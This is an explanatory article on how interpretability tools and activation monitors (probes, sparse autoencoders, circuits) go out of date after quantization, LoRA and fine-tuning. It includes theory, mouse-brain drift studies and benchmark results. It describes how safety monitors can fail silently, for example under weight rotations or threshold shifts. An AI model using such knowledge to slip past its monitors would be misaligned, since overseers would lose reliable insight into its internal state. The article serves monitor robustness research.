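# How interpretability results go out of date when a model's weights change

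## What interpretability results describe, and how a model's weights change

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A language model consists of an architecture, which determines how many layers it has and how they connect, and weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers design the architecture and the training process but do not write the weights, and they usually do not know how the weights produce the model's answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the trained network, and their findings describe one particular set of weights. But developers keep changing the weights as they compress models to make them cheaper to run, train them further or replace them, and a description of the old weights may not fit the new ones.

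*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

Personal data, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, is a convenient example because researchers have used both approaches on it. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that the interpretability company built for the Japanese technology firm Rakuten, to filter personal data out of messages to Rakuten's AI agent. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer who collects user queries as training material and wants to leave out any that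 contain personal data.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads, which move information from one token's position to another. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position using units called neurons. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a particular layer and token for a particular input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt even though the weights stay the same.

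Most interpretability tools for language models are applied to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Layer 20 can therefore read what layer 3 added, unless a layer in between removed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model from Meta that Goodfire used, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

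A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. "The text contains personal data" is such a feature if prompts with personal data produce activations further along some direction than other prompts do.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one property. In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) built one for e-mail addresses. They searched a public collection of text for passages containing an address, drew an equal number of passages without personal data, ran both sets through the model and averaged the residual-stream activations over each passage to get a vector a. They then fitted a vector θ so that σ(θ·a), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, is near 1 for passages with an address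 and near 0 for the rest. They repeated this at every layer and kept the most accurate probe, which is one direction at one layer.

Other designs read the activations differently. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. Goodfire's probes classify each token separately as part of a name, address, phone number or e-mail address, or as none of these. There is no particular reason to expect a probe fitted to averages to work on single tokens, so the choice of which activations to read, and whether to average them, is as much a part of the probe as θ is.

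An activation monitor is a probe that a developer runs while the model is in use, to flag inputs or behaviour of concern. Such a probe is attractive, Duan explains, because it uses fewer resources than a second model acting as a guard, adds little delay and reads the model's internal state as well as its text. Developers often train a monitor once and leave it fixed while they update the model, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026).

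Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive, here a prompt with personal data, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, while a monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises a flag. If an update lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but the monitor might stop flagging anything.

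Unusually, the probe in the Rakuten monitor reads a "sidecar", a small model that runs beside the one that answers users. Because the probe was fitted to the sidecar's weights, Rakuten could replace the answering model without affecting the probe. This works for personal data, which is in the text for any model to process, but it would not work for a property of the answering model's own state, such as an impending refusal.

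A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no concept to begin with. It is a dictionary trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries, which researchers call latents. In the version that Frikha and colleagues use, an encoder subtracts a fixed vector b from the activation a, multiplies the result by a matrix E, keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(a − b))

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as â = Dz + b, where D is a second matrix. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared error ‖a − â‖² small over a large body of text. The list z is much longer than the activation (32,768 latents against 4,096 numbers in Goodfire's case), but only a few of its entries are active at a time. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it contributes to the rebuilt vector.

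People attach labels such as "personal data" to the latents only after this procedure. Frikha and colleagues took 1,538 passages with e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the energy company's e-mail, and ranked the latents by how strongly they were active from the address onwards. They assumed that the top latents encode personal data. More commonly, researchers show a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and ask it to describe the latent. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a description records when a latent is active but not how switching it off would change the model's computation.

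A feature map lists the features found in a model, with a direction and a label for each. To make one, researchers fit a dictionary to the model's activations and fit labels to the dictionary's behaviour on a sample of text. Goodfire's detector adds a third fit because it is a classifier that takes SAE latents as input. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several models or checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at once.

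A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that causes a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual approach, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges run through the residual stream from one node's output to the input of any later node. Nodes can also be smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single neurons, and other work uses SAE latents.

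Researchers use activation patching to find the nodes that matter. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that differs in the relevant detail, copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measure how far the answer shifts. Patching every component takes many runs, so they often estimate all the effects at once from gradients. They then test whether the circuit is necessary (removing it harms the behaviour) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces it).

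In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for personal-data circuits in models they had fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 passages for each of three types of data (names, locations and race) and replaced the personal detail with a similar one, turning "Mr. John Smith" into "Mr. Heidi Smith" or Berlin into New York. They scored each connection by how much it contributed to predicting the true detail, kept the top 5% or 1%, and looked for connections common to all three types. This circuit explains how a model reproduces personal data it memorised in training. Recognising personal data in a prompt is a different behaviour and may well depend on other components.

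A probe and an SAE are fitted to a model's activations. A circuit is fitted to its components and connections, and also depends on the prompts, score and cut-off that its discoverers chose. Head 7 of layer 10 keeps that name after any amount of fine-tuning, whatever it now does, so a matching name doesn't show that an earlier result still holds.

### How the weights change

The main kinds of update run, roughly, from the smallest change to the largest.

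| Update | What changes | Do layers still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Numerical precision of the weights, sometimes of the activations too | Yes |
| LoRA, as a separate or merged adapter | A small low-rank addition to chosen weight matrices | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Any weight, through training on chosen examples | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Any weight, through training on a reward for the model's own outputs | Yes |
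| Continued pretraining | Any weight, through further training on a large body of text | Usually |
| Learning during deployment | Some or all weights, repeatedly, while the model is in use | Usually |
| New model generation | Everything, often including the architecture | Usually not |

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which introduces a rounding error in each weight. It involves no new training objective.

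LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula W′ = W + γBA, where W is an original weight matrix, γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices that together have far fewer entries than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 between them, under 1% as many. Because W doesn't change, one server can hold many such adapters and apply a different one for each customer. A developer can also add γBA into W permanently, and the merged model computes the same function up to rounding. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantized model.

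Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It can perform about as well as LoRA on a typical task, but Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, which is a good reason to test the methods separately.

The categories overlap. Developers combine LoRA, which limits which numbers can change, with reinforcement learning, which is defined by what the training rewards. The order isn't strict either, because the size of a change depends on how one measures it. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers)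 left only 6% to 15% unchanged. By this measure, reinforcement learning belongs above full fine-tuning in the table.

Some of this sparsity comes from how the weights are stored. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the common 16-bit format bf16 cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, so small updates are lost to rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity vanishes at higher precision, and attributes the pattern to a bias in where reinforcement learning makes its updates, which bf16 makes more visible. The changes that do register are spread over nearly all the weight matrices and, unlike LoRA's, are close to full rank. The number of altered weights does not measure how far any particular direction in the residual stream has moved.

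An old tool can be tried on the new model only if the layers still match. Duan defines an update as a change in weights or numerical precision that keeps the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so that layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it. Quantization, LoRA, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning normally qualify. Continued pretraining does too, unless the developer adds layers or vocabulary. A new generation may have a different number of layers and a residual stream of a different width, in which case the old θ has the wrong length and the probe cannot run. If the architecture is unchanged, a frozen probe (one fitted to the earlier version and applied as it is) will run without an error message and return a score, whether or not that score is correct.

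### Three ways for a result to fail

After an update, the tool may no longer detect the signal. For example, the e-mail probe might score prompts with addresses no higher than prompts without them. The model may no longer represent the property at that layer, or it may represent it along a different direction, which is called representational drift. Duan distinguishes these cases by training a new probe on the updated model's activations. If the new probe succeeds, the information survived and only the old direction is out of date.

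An SAE may still work when the label on one of its latents is wrong. If fine-tuning teaches a model to redact anything resembling an identifier, the latent labelled "personal data" might also become active on order numbers and product codes. The SAE could still reconstruct activations as accurately as before, since its reconstruction error does not depend on the labels. The label may also have been poor from the start, if it came from a narrow sample such as one company's e-mail. Someone who tested the label only after the update would then wrongly attribute the problem to the update.

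An explanation of how a model does something may no longer be true after its weights change. For example, researchers might identify a circuit of a dozen attention heads that carry a person's name to the output, but after further training, other heads may do this instead. A probe for names might be unaffected, because it detects whether the information is present in the activations, not whether later layers use it.

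A change to the weights can also break a probe while leaving the model's output and a description of its circuits intact, and one quantization method comes close to doing this. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) multiply the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix Q, in effect a rotation, to spread out extreme values that are hard to round. They fold Q into the weights that write to the stream and its inverse into the weights that read from it. The only other operation on the stream divides each vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change, so the model's output is the same before any rounding. Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that such a rotation is possible. But a frozen probe that used to compute θ·a now computes θ·(Qa). In two dimensions, if personal data lay along the horizontal axis and Q is a quarter turn, the probe now measures whatever used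 to lie along the vertical axis. A description of a circuit in terms of heads remains true, because the same heads still pass the same information to each other.

Developers normally check an updated model by its outputs, such as benchmark scores, refusals of harmful requests, or perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. These tests can miss all of these failures. The model's answers don't depend on a probe that only reads its activations, or on the wording of a label, so benchmark scores don't fall when either goes wrong. Different circuits can also produce the same answers. The monitor's own record is little help, because a probe that has stopped detecting personal data returns low scores, as it would if users had stopped typing any. Duan calls this kind of failure invisible without re-measurement. Re-measuring a probe means running labelled prompts through the updated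 model and computing the AUC again. For a latent, it means checking again which texts activate it, and for a circuit, it means repeating the patching.

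## Theory: why a change in weights can break a fixed description

A layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying an internal vector u by a weight matrix W. After an update the matrix is W + ΔW, so the layer writes Wu + ΔWu instead of Wu. If ΔWu is perpendicular to Wu and half as long, the result points about 27° away from the old direction. Later layers read the sum of all such changes, and their own weights have changed too. A frozen probe or SAE still uses the old directions, and we can use simple models to estimate how much accuracy it loses as a result.

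### A probe whose direction has turned

Suppose a probe detects e-mail addresses from the activations at one layer. The activations are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, centred on zero for prompts without an address and on a point 3 units away for prompts with one. The best probe points from the first centre to the second. A prompt with an address then scores 3 higher on average than a prompt without one, and the difference between two such scores has a variance of 2. The probability that the prompt with an address scores higher, which is the AUC, is therefore Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

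Now suppose that an update turns the informative direction by an angle α and changes nothing else. Only the part of the separation that lies along the old direction, 3 cos α, still affects the frozen probe's scores:

AUC = Φ(3 cos α / √2)

A new probe would still reach 0.983. The last column below assumes that the developer keeps the original threshold of 1.5, midway between the two classes.

| Turn | Frozen probe's AUC | Addresses missed at the old threshold |
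|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.983 | 6.7% |
| 30° | 0.967 | 13.6% |
| 60° | 0.856 | 50.0% |
| 75° | 0.71 | 76.5% |
| 90° | 0.5 | 93.3% |

The AUC falls slowly at first because the cosine of a small angle is close to 1. At 60° the AUC might still look tolerable, although the monitor misses half of the addresses. Large angles between directions are common in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so if a feature moved to a random new direction, the old probe would have an AUC of about 0.51.

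An update can also shift all the activations together without changing the direction. Fine-tuning on customer-service chats, for example, might add roughly the same vector to every activation, and part of that vector might lie along the probe. If this raises every score by 1.5, the AUC stays at 0.983. But prompts without an address now score 1.5 on average, which is the threshold, so the false-positive rate rises from 6.7% to 50%. If the scores fell by 1.5 instead, the monitor would miss half of the addresses and raise almost no false alarms. A new threshold corrects either shift, but it can't restore ranking accuracy lost to a rotation.

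In practice, training does rotate directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares probes trained before and after GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The new probes separate reasoning from factual recall almost perfectly, but they point in different directions from the old ones, mainly in the middle and late layers. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), correcting for rotation removed only about half of the drift in old probes. Removing the rest also required some stretching or shearing, confined to roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

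This rotation can be traced to the weights. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to limit how far fine-tuning rotates the dominant directions of the weight matrices. Models trained this way have activations that stay closer to those of the base model. Duan found that frozen probes often lose accuracy after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization.

### The cost of keeping an old dictionary

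An SAE reconstructs the whole activation, so its staleness needs a different measure. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives one for a simplified SAE. The paper studies successive generations of models, each trained on text written by its predecessors, but the algebra applies to any weight update.

The simplified version is a linear autoencoder. It has k latents, whose decoder directions are at right angles to each other, and no limit on how many can be active at once. Its latents are z = Dᵀa and it rebuilds the activation as â = DDᵀa. The matrix P = DDᵀ projects each activation onto the subspace that the k directions span. If the activations average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, the expected squared error is

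L = tr[(I − P)Σ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In words, the error is the variance in the directions that the dictionary leaves out. It is smallest when the k latents cover the k directions of greatest variance, which is the solution that principal component analysis gives.

Let P₀ be the best projection before the update, and Σₜ and Pₜ the covariance and best projection after it. The staleness penalty is the error of the old dictionary minus the error of a refitted one:

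S = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

It cannot be negative, because no projection of the same size has a lower error on the new activations than Pₜ.

Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the dictionary has a single latent. The best latent lies along the horizontal axis and leaves an error of 1. If an update rotates the whole distribution by 30°, the old latent captures 4 cos²30° + 1 sin²30° = 3.25 of the total variance of 5, so its error rises to 1.75. A refitted latent would rotate with the distribution and have an error of 1 again, so the penalty for keeping the old latent is 0.75.

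With more latents, the comparison is between two subspaces, and the principal angles describe how far apart they lie, one dimension at a time. Let s be the sum of the squared sines of these angles, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the variances of the new activations along their principal directions. Gupte and colleagues prove that

(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) s ≤ S ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d) s

The old subspace misses an amount s of the directions it should cover and covers an equal amount of directions it should leave out. Each unit it misses loses between λ_k and λ₁ of variance, and each unit it wrongly covers recovers between λ_d and λ_{k+1}. In the two-dimensional example, the lower and upper bounds on the net loss both equal (4 − 1) sin²30° = 0.75. Because the sine is squared, small turns lose little variance, and a turn of 10° would lose only 0.09.

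The same disturbance can turn one dictionary much further than another. Suppose an update gives two uncorrelated coordinates a covariance of 0.5. The direction of greatest variance turns by about 9° if their variances are 4 and 1, but by about 32° if they are 4 and 3.5. The general bound in the paper also has the gap between λ_k and λ_{k+1} before the update in its denominator. A dictionary is therefore more fragile when the last direction it includes has barely more variance than the first one it leaves out.

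Reconstruction error can rise without the dictionary going stale. If the variances 4 and 1 became 8 and 2, the error would double, but a refitted dictionary would do no better, so the penalty would be zero. Gupte and colleagues make the same point with a stylised model of repeated training in which each generation adds equal variance in every direction, so the best dictionary never changes. If each generation instead estimates its covariance from a finite sample, the best dictionary does change, because sampling errors differ between directions and accumulate.

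Growing variance can still affect latents that have a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent is active whenever its input is above 2 or below -2. If the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the latent is active on about 5% of tokens. If the variance grows to 4, it is active on about 32%. Its direction has not changed, but someone checking its label would find it active on much more text.

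### Equal reconstruction, different latents

A low reconstruction error shows that a dictionary covers the right subspace. It does not show how the information is divided among the latents. Gupte and colleagues demonstrate this by multiplying the decoder by an orthogonal matrix Q to get a second dictionary, D′ = DQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

D′D′ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

and the two dictionaries rebuild every activation identically. Their latents differ, however, because z′ = Qᵀz. QuaRot rotates the model's activations under a fixed tool, whereas here the activations stay the same and the tool's own axes turn.

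Suppose the first latent carries all the information about e-mail addresses, with the same 3-unit separation as before, and the second carries none. If Q is a rotation of 45°, the new latents are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each separates the classes by 2.12 units and has an AUC of 0.933 (after flipping the sign of the second). If a rotation in more dimensions spread the concept evenly over 64 latents, each would have an AUC of about 0.60. A probe that uses all the latents would still have an AUC of 0.983, because for any weights c on the old latents, the weights Qᵀc on the new latents give the same score.

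For a feature map, this means a refitted dictionary can reconstruct as well as the original but have no single latent that fits the label "personal data". The argument shows only that this can happen. In Gupte and colleagues' experiments, it appeared clearly in the smaller of two models and inconsistently in the larger one.

A real SAE probably behaves differently from the linear autoencoder, where every Q is equally good because nothing favours one set of axes over another. An SAE can have only a few latents active at a time, and a concept spread over 64 of them would take up much of that limit, so training favours dictionaries that concentrate each concept in fewer latents.

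The penalty also may not carry over to Goodfire's SAE. The linear dictionary has fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, while Goodfire's SAE has eight times as many. That many directions can span the entire space both before and after an update, leaving no angle between the old subspace and the new one. Such an SAE goes stale because the few latents its encoder activates no longer add up to the activation. Gupte and colleagues describe their theory as a proxy, and it does not predict which layers will drift most or that every measure of an SAE will get worse.

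### Features that turn, fade or overlap

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of why training moves features. It studies catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at one task while training on another. This happens partly for the same reason that a frozen probe can fail. Later layers have learned to read a feature along a certain direction, and the feature may no longer lie along it.

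They write the activation as a sum, a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, in which fᵢ is how active feature i is on a given input and vᵢ is a vector whose direction and length show how the layer encodes it. Training can rotate vᵢ or change its length. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions (researchers call this superposition), so the vectors cannot all be at right angles, and a reader of one feature picks up interference from others. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer encodes a feature by its allocated capacity:

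Cᵢ = (vᵢ·vᵢ)² / Σⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of unit length at 60° to each other each have a capacity of 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94.

On this account, a feature can lose capacity by rotating towards another feature (overlap) or by shrinking while it overlaps with others (fading). Later layers cannot restore capacity that an earlier layer has lost. A feature can also keep its full capacity but change direction or length, so that later layers process it incorrectly. Adjusting those layers would correct this.

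The distinction also matters for probes. In the e-mail example, halving the separation from 3 to 1.5 lowers the AUC to 0.856, the same value that a 60° turn gives. Training a new probe would restore the AUC after the turn but not after the fading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a case in which newly trained probes also lost accuracy, because the model's training had removed the information.

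*PRISM* (2026) similarly divides a bound on how much a model's loss can change between two versions into terms for scale (the size of the activations), shape (their geometry) and head (how much the two versions' output layers differ when applied to the same features). Standard LoRA freezes the output layer, so the head term is zero. The most aggressive quantization usually made activations larger, while fine-tuning could make them larger or smaller.

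#### A model simple enough to solve

To find out which features move, Masip and colleagues analyse a network with one layer of features and a readout vector w, which predicts a label as ŷ = w·a. (They call w a probe, but it belongs to the network and trains along with it.) After learning task A, the network trains on task B with a new readout. With squared error and step size η, the average change in a feature's vector is

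Δvᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y)fᵢ] w

where y is the correct label and E is the average over task B's data. A feature therefore moves only along the new task's readout, and only as far as its activity correlates with the prediction error.

In the best case, the tasks share no features. A feature that is never active in task B has fᵢ = 0 and does not move, unless the optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks it. The worst case in the analysis is a feature that is strongly active in both tasks but predicts opposite things in them. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task are also at risk, because training does not reward keeping them distinct. By this reasoning, if e-mail addresses appear throughout a set of customer e-mails but have no bearing on the replies, fine-tuning on those e-mails should disturb a feature for e-mail addresses more than fine-tuning on chess games would.

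Adding readouts can leave fewer dimensions in which a feature is safe from change, as few as m − p with p readouts on a layer of m dimensions. If old and new tasks share their readouts, training on B also pushes features away from the readouts for A's classes, because the correct score for those classes is now always zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this push is weak as long as the network does not misclassify new examples as old classes.

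Masip and colleagues then trained such a network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, on five synthetic tasks in sequence. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks used different features. When the tasks shared all their features, the network lost 21% of its earlier accuracy if the features predicted the same things in each task, 33% if they predicted opposite things, and 36% if the old features were irrelevant to the new task.

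The 21% loss is surprising, since the tasks agreed completely. The features had grown longer, which made the old readout's estimates of their strength wrong, but they had kept their directions, so linear probes for the old task lost almost nothing. When the tasks conflicted, the probes lost 16% even though the features' measured capacity had risen. The old task had relied on the features' previous arrangement relative to one another to cancel interference, and that arrangement had changed, so an old distinction may not be readable even when capacity is high.

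Adding layers increased forgetting, even for tasks with no features in common. The best case is therefore a weaker guide to language models, which have dozens of layers and feature vectors that all depend on shared weights.

#### The test on an image classifier

Features in a real network are not known in advance, so Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder to track them. They trained a small vision transformer (an image classifier with a language model's architecture) on five pairs of classes from the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one pair at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. They fitted one crosscoder to the checkpoints from all five stages. The checkpoints share the crosscoder's latents, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, which they used as the feature's vector at that stage.

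Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training continued. For the five most important latents of each pair, overlap changed little in the penultimate layer, but the decoder vectors became shorter. To test whether misreading caused the loss, the researchers built new output layers from the moved decoder vectors. If the features had only turned, this should have restored accuracy. It did for the first pair but helped only marginally with the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. When all the classes shared one output layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap mattered more.

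The experiment is small, and its authors call it preliminary. The transformer has six layers and a width of 128, and the crosscoder has only 192 latents. The crosscoder's training also penalises long decoder vectors, which could account for some of the apparent fading. Distinguishing between turning, fading and overlap seems more useful than the finding about which one dominates, because that finding changed with the design of the output layer.

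### Representational drift in brains

The term representational drift comes from neuroscience, where it describes changes in how neurons respond to the same stimulus or task while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze where the wall colour indicated whether to turn left or right. They recorded the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for about a month while the mice performed almost perfectly. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship with the animal's behaviour over intervals of 10 to 20 days.

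A linear decoder, the equivalent of a probe, stayed useful for longer than most individual neurons did. One trained on a single day's activity could still distinguish left-turn from right-turn trials above chance weeks later, though its accuracy fell over time. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5% switched from one to the other. A neuron that loses its preference removes some of the decoder's signal, while one that switches adds signal for the wrong answer. Driscoll and colleagues also note that in a space with many dimensions, most changes are nearly perpendicular to any particular decoder and so barely affect it.

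Some neuroscientists suspected that drift was an artefact, caused by something such as electrodes slipping towards different cells. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a meeting of about 100 researchers at which five initially voted for such explanations, and none definitely held to them by the end. The amount of drift also varies by region. It is large in the hippocampus and parietal cortex, while face-responsive neurons in monkeys kept the same responses for up to a year. Some drift may come from changes in how animals look at a stimulus, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*.

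In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020), Rule, Loback and colleagues used the maze recordings to study how much adjustment a decoder needs. They decoded the mouse's position, speed and heading, which is harder than telling left from right. Decoders trained on one day got steadily worse on more distant days. A single decoder fitted to all the days together did only slightly worse than a new one for each day, and much better than it would have if the drift had been random. But some of the drift lay along the directions that carried the information, so any fixed decoder would eventually fail.

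Letting the decoder's weights change by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match daily refitting. Rule and colleagues also tried a simple learning rule that adjusts the weights after each prediction error. To match the decoder fitted to all days, it had to change the weights by about 10% a day, or under 4% when they pooled 1,238 neurons from several mice. Random drift would have required changes of 93% a day.

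These rates do not apply to language models, because the mice kept doing the same task, while a developer usually changes a model's weights to change what it does, often in one large step. However, *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compares drift in the mouse visual cortex with drift in image-recognition networks under several kinds of noise, and finds a strong similarity in geometry when the noise randomly switches off units.

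The learning rule also received the mouse's true position as feedback. The equivalent for an activation monitor would be a steady supply of labelled prompts from each new version, which a monitor in use would lack. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a decoder that needs no labels after the first day. It infers how each neuron has changed from its correlations with the others, and it stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance. It worked best when a few neurons changed abruptly and the rest stayed the same, because a large change is easier to distinguish from noise than many small ones. The mouse recordings contained more of these abrupt changes than a gradual random walk would produce.

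## Before-and-after tests of activation monitors

The direct way to test whether a monitor still works after a model update is to train a probe on the old version, freeze it, and compute its AUC on both versions with the same labelled prompts. Duan ran the broadest of these tests in June 2026 and found that fine-tuning often worsens the performance of frozen probes, while quantization rarely does. AUC fell much less in later tests on other models, but in one of those tests, some monitors raised many more false alarms after an update even though their AUC had hardly changed.

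### The benchmark

Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two open chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it (about 2 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion). The harmfulness probes separate harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The personal-data probes separate texts that contain personal information from texts with none labelled. The refusal probes use XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming wording ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. For the high-stakes probes, Duan wrote low-stakes and high-stakes templates matched by topic and generated prompts from them.

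Each task had up to 1,000 prompts, and Duan used 70% of them for training. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At each layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. INT8 and NF4 store weights in 8 and 4 bits, and GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights. W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Three updates were rank-16 LoRA adapters, which Duan trained to follow general instructions, to refuse harmful requests, and to rewrite text without personal data. Another three were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for the NF4 model, trained on safety data.

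A "cell" is one probe, for one task at one layer of one model, after one update. The full design has 2,880 cells, but GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 versions were available only for Qwen, which leaves 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes with an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update counted, and every probe met that threshold.

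### Results by type of update

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appears in both models and doesn't depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantization as a whole and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning.

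The cells are not independent, however. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six trained adapters and the 240 QLoRA cells from two, with many probes applied to each updated model. Duan computed the confidence intervals as if every cell were a separate observation, so they are too narrow. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is so large that this hardly matters there, but it does matter for the finding that QLoRA is worse than LoRA. The LoRA and QLoRA medians differ by 0.020, and when Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the medians differed by up to 0.024. The comparison is also uneven because Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA average includes the instruction and privacy adapters. Safety training harmed the harmfulness probes more than privacy training did.

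Merging an adapter made almost no difference, as expected. The median difference between matched cells was zero, and 98% of the cells with a big drop in the merged or unmerged version had one in both. This result is mainly a check that the measurements are sound. Changing layers would not have helped much. Quantization had little effect at any depth, while LoRA lowered the AUC at most layers and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

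Duan attributes the mild effect of quantization to its designers' efforts to preserve the model's outputs, a constraint that fine-tuning lacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rotation in QuaRot preserves the outputs exactly and would still ruin a frozen probe. Another factor is that the methods in the benchmark leave the axes of the residual stream unchanged. Rounding errors also probably push activations in many unrelated directions, most of them nearly perpendicular to any given probe, while training pushes them consistently in whatever direction lowers the loss. Duan did not measure which directions moved, so the benchmark can't confirm this. Quantization is not always harmless, since it lowered probes' AUC by up to 0.036 on a 3-billion-parameter model in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

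### Results by monitor

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in recall at 1% / 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −0.067 / −0.138 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −0.100 / −0.087 |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −0.117 / −0.069 |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −0.033 / −0.017 |

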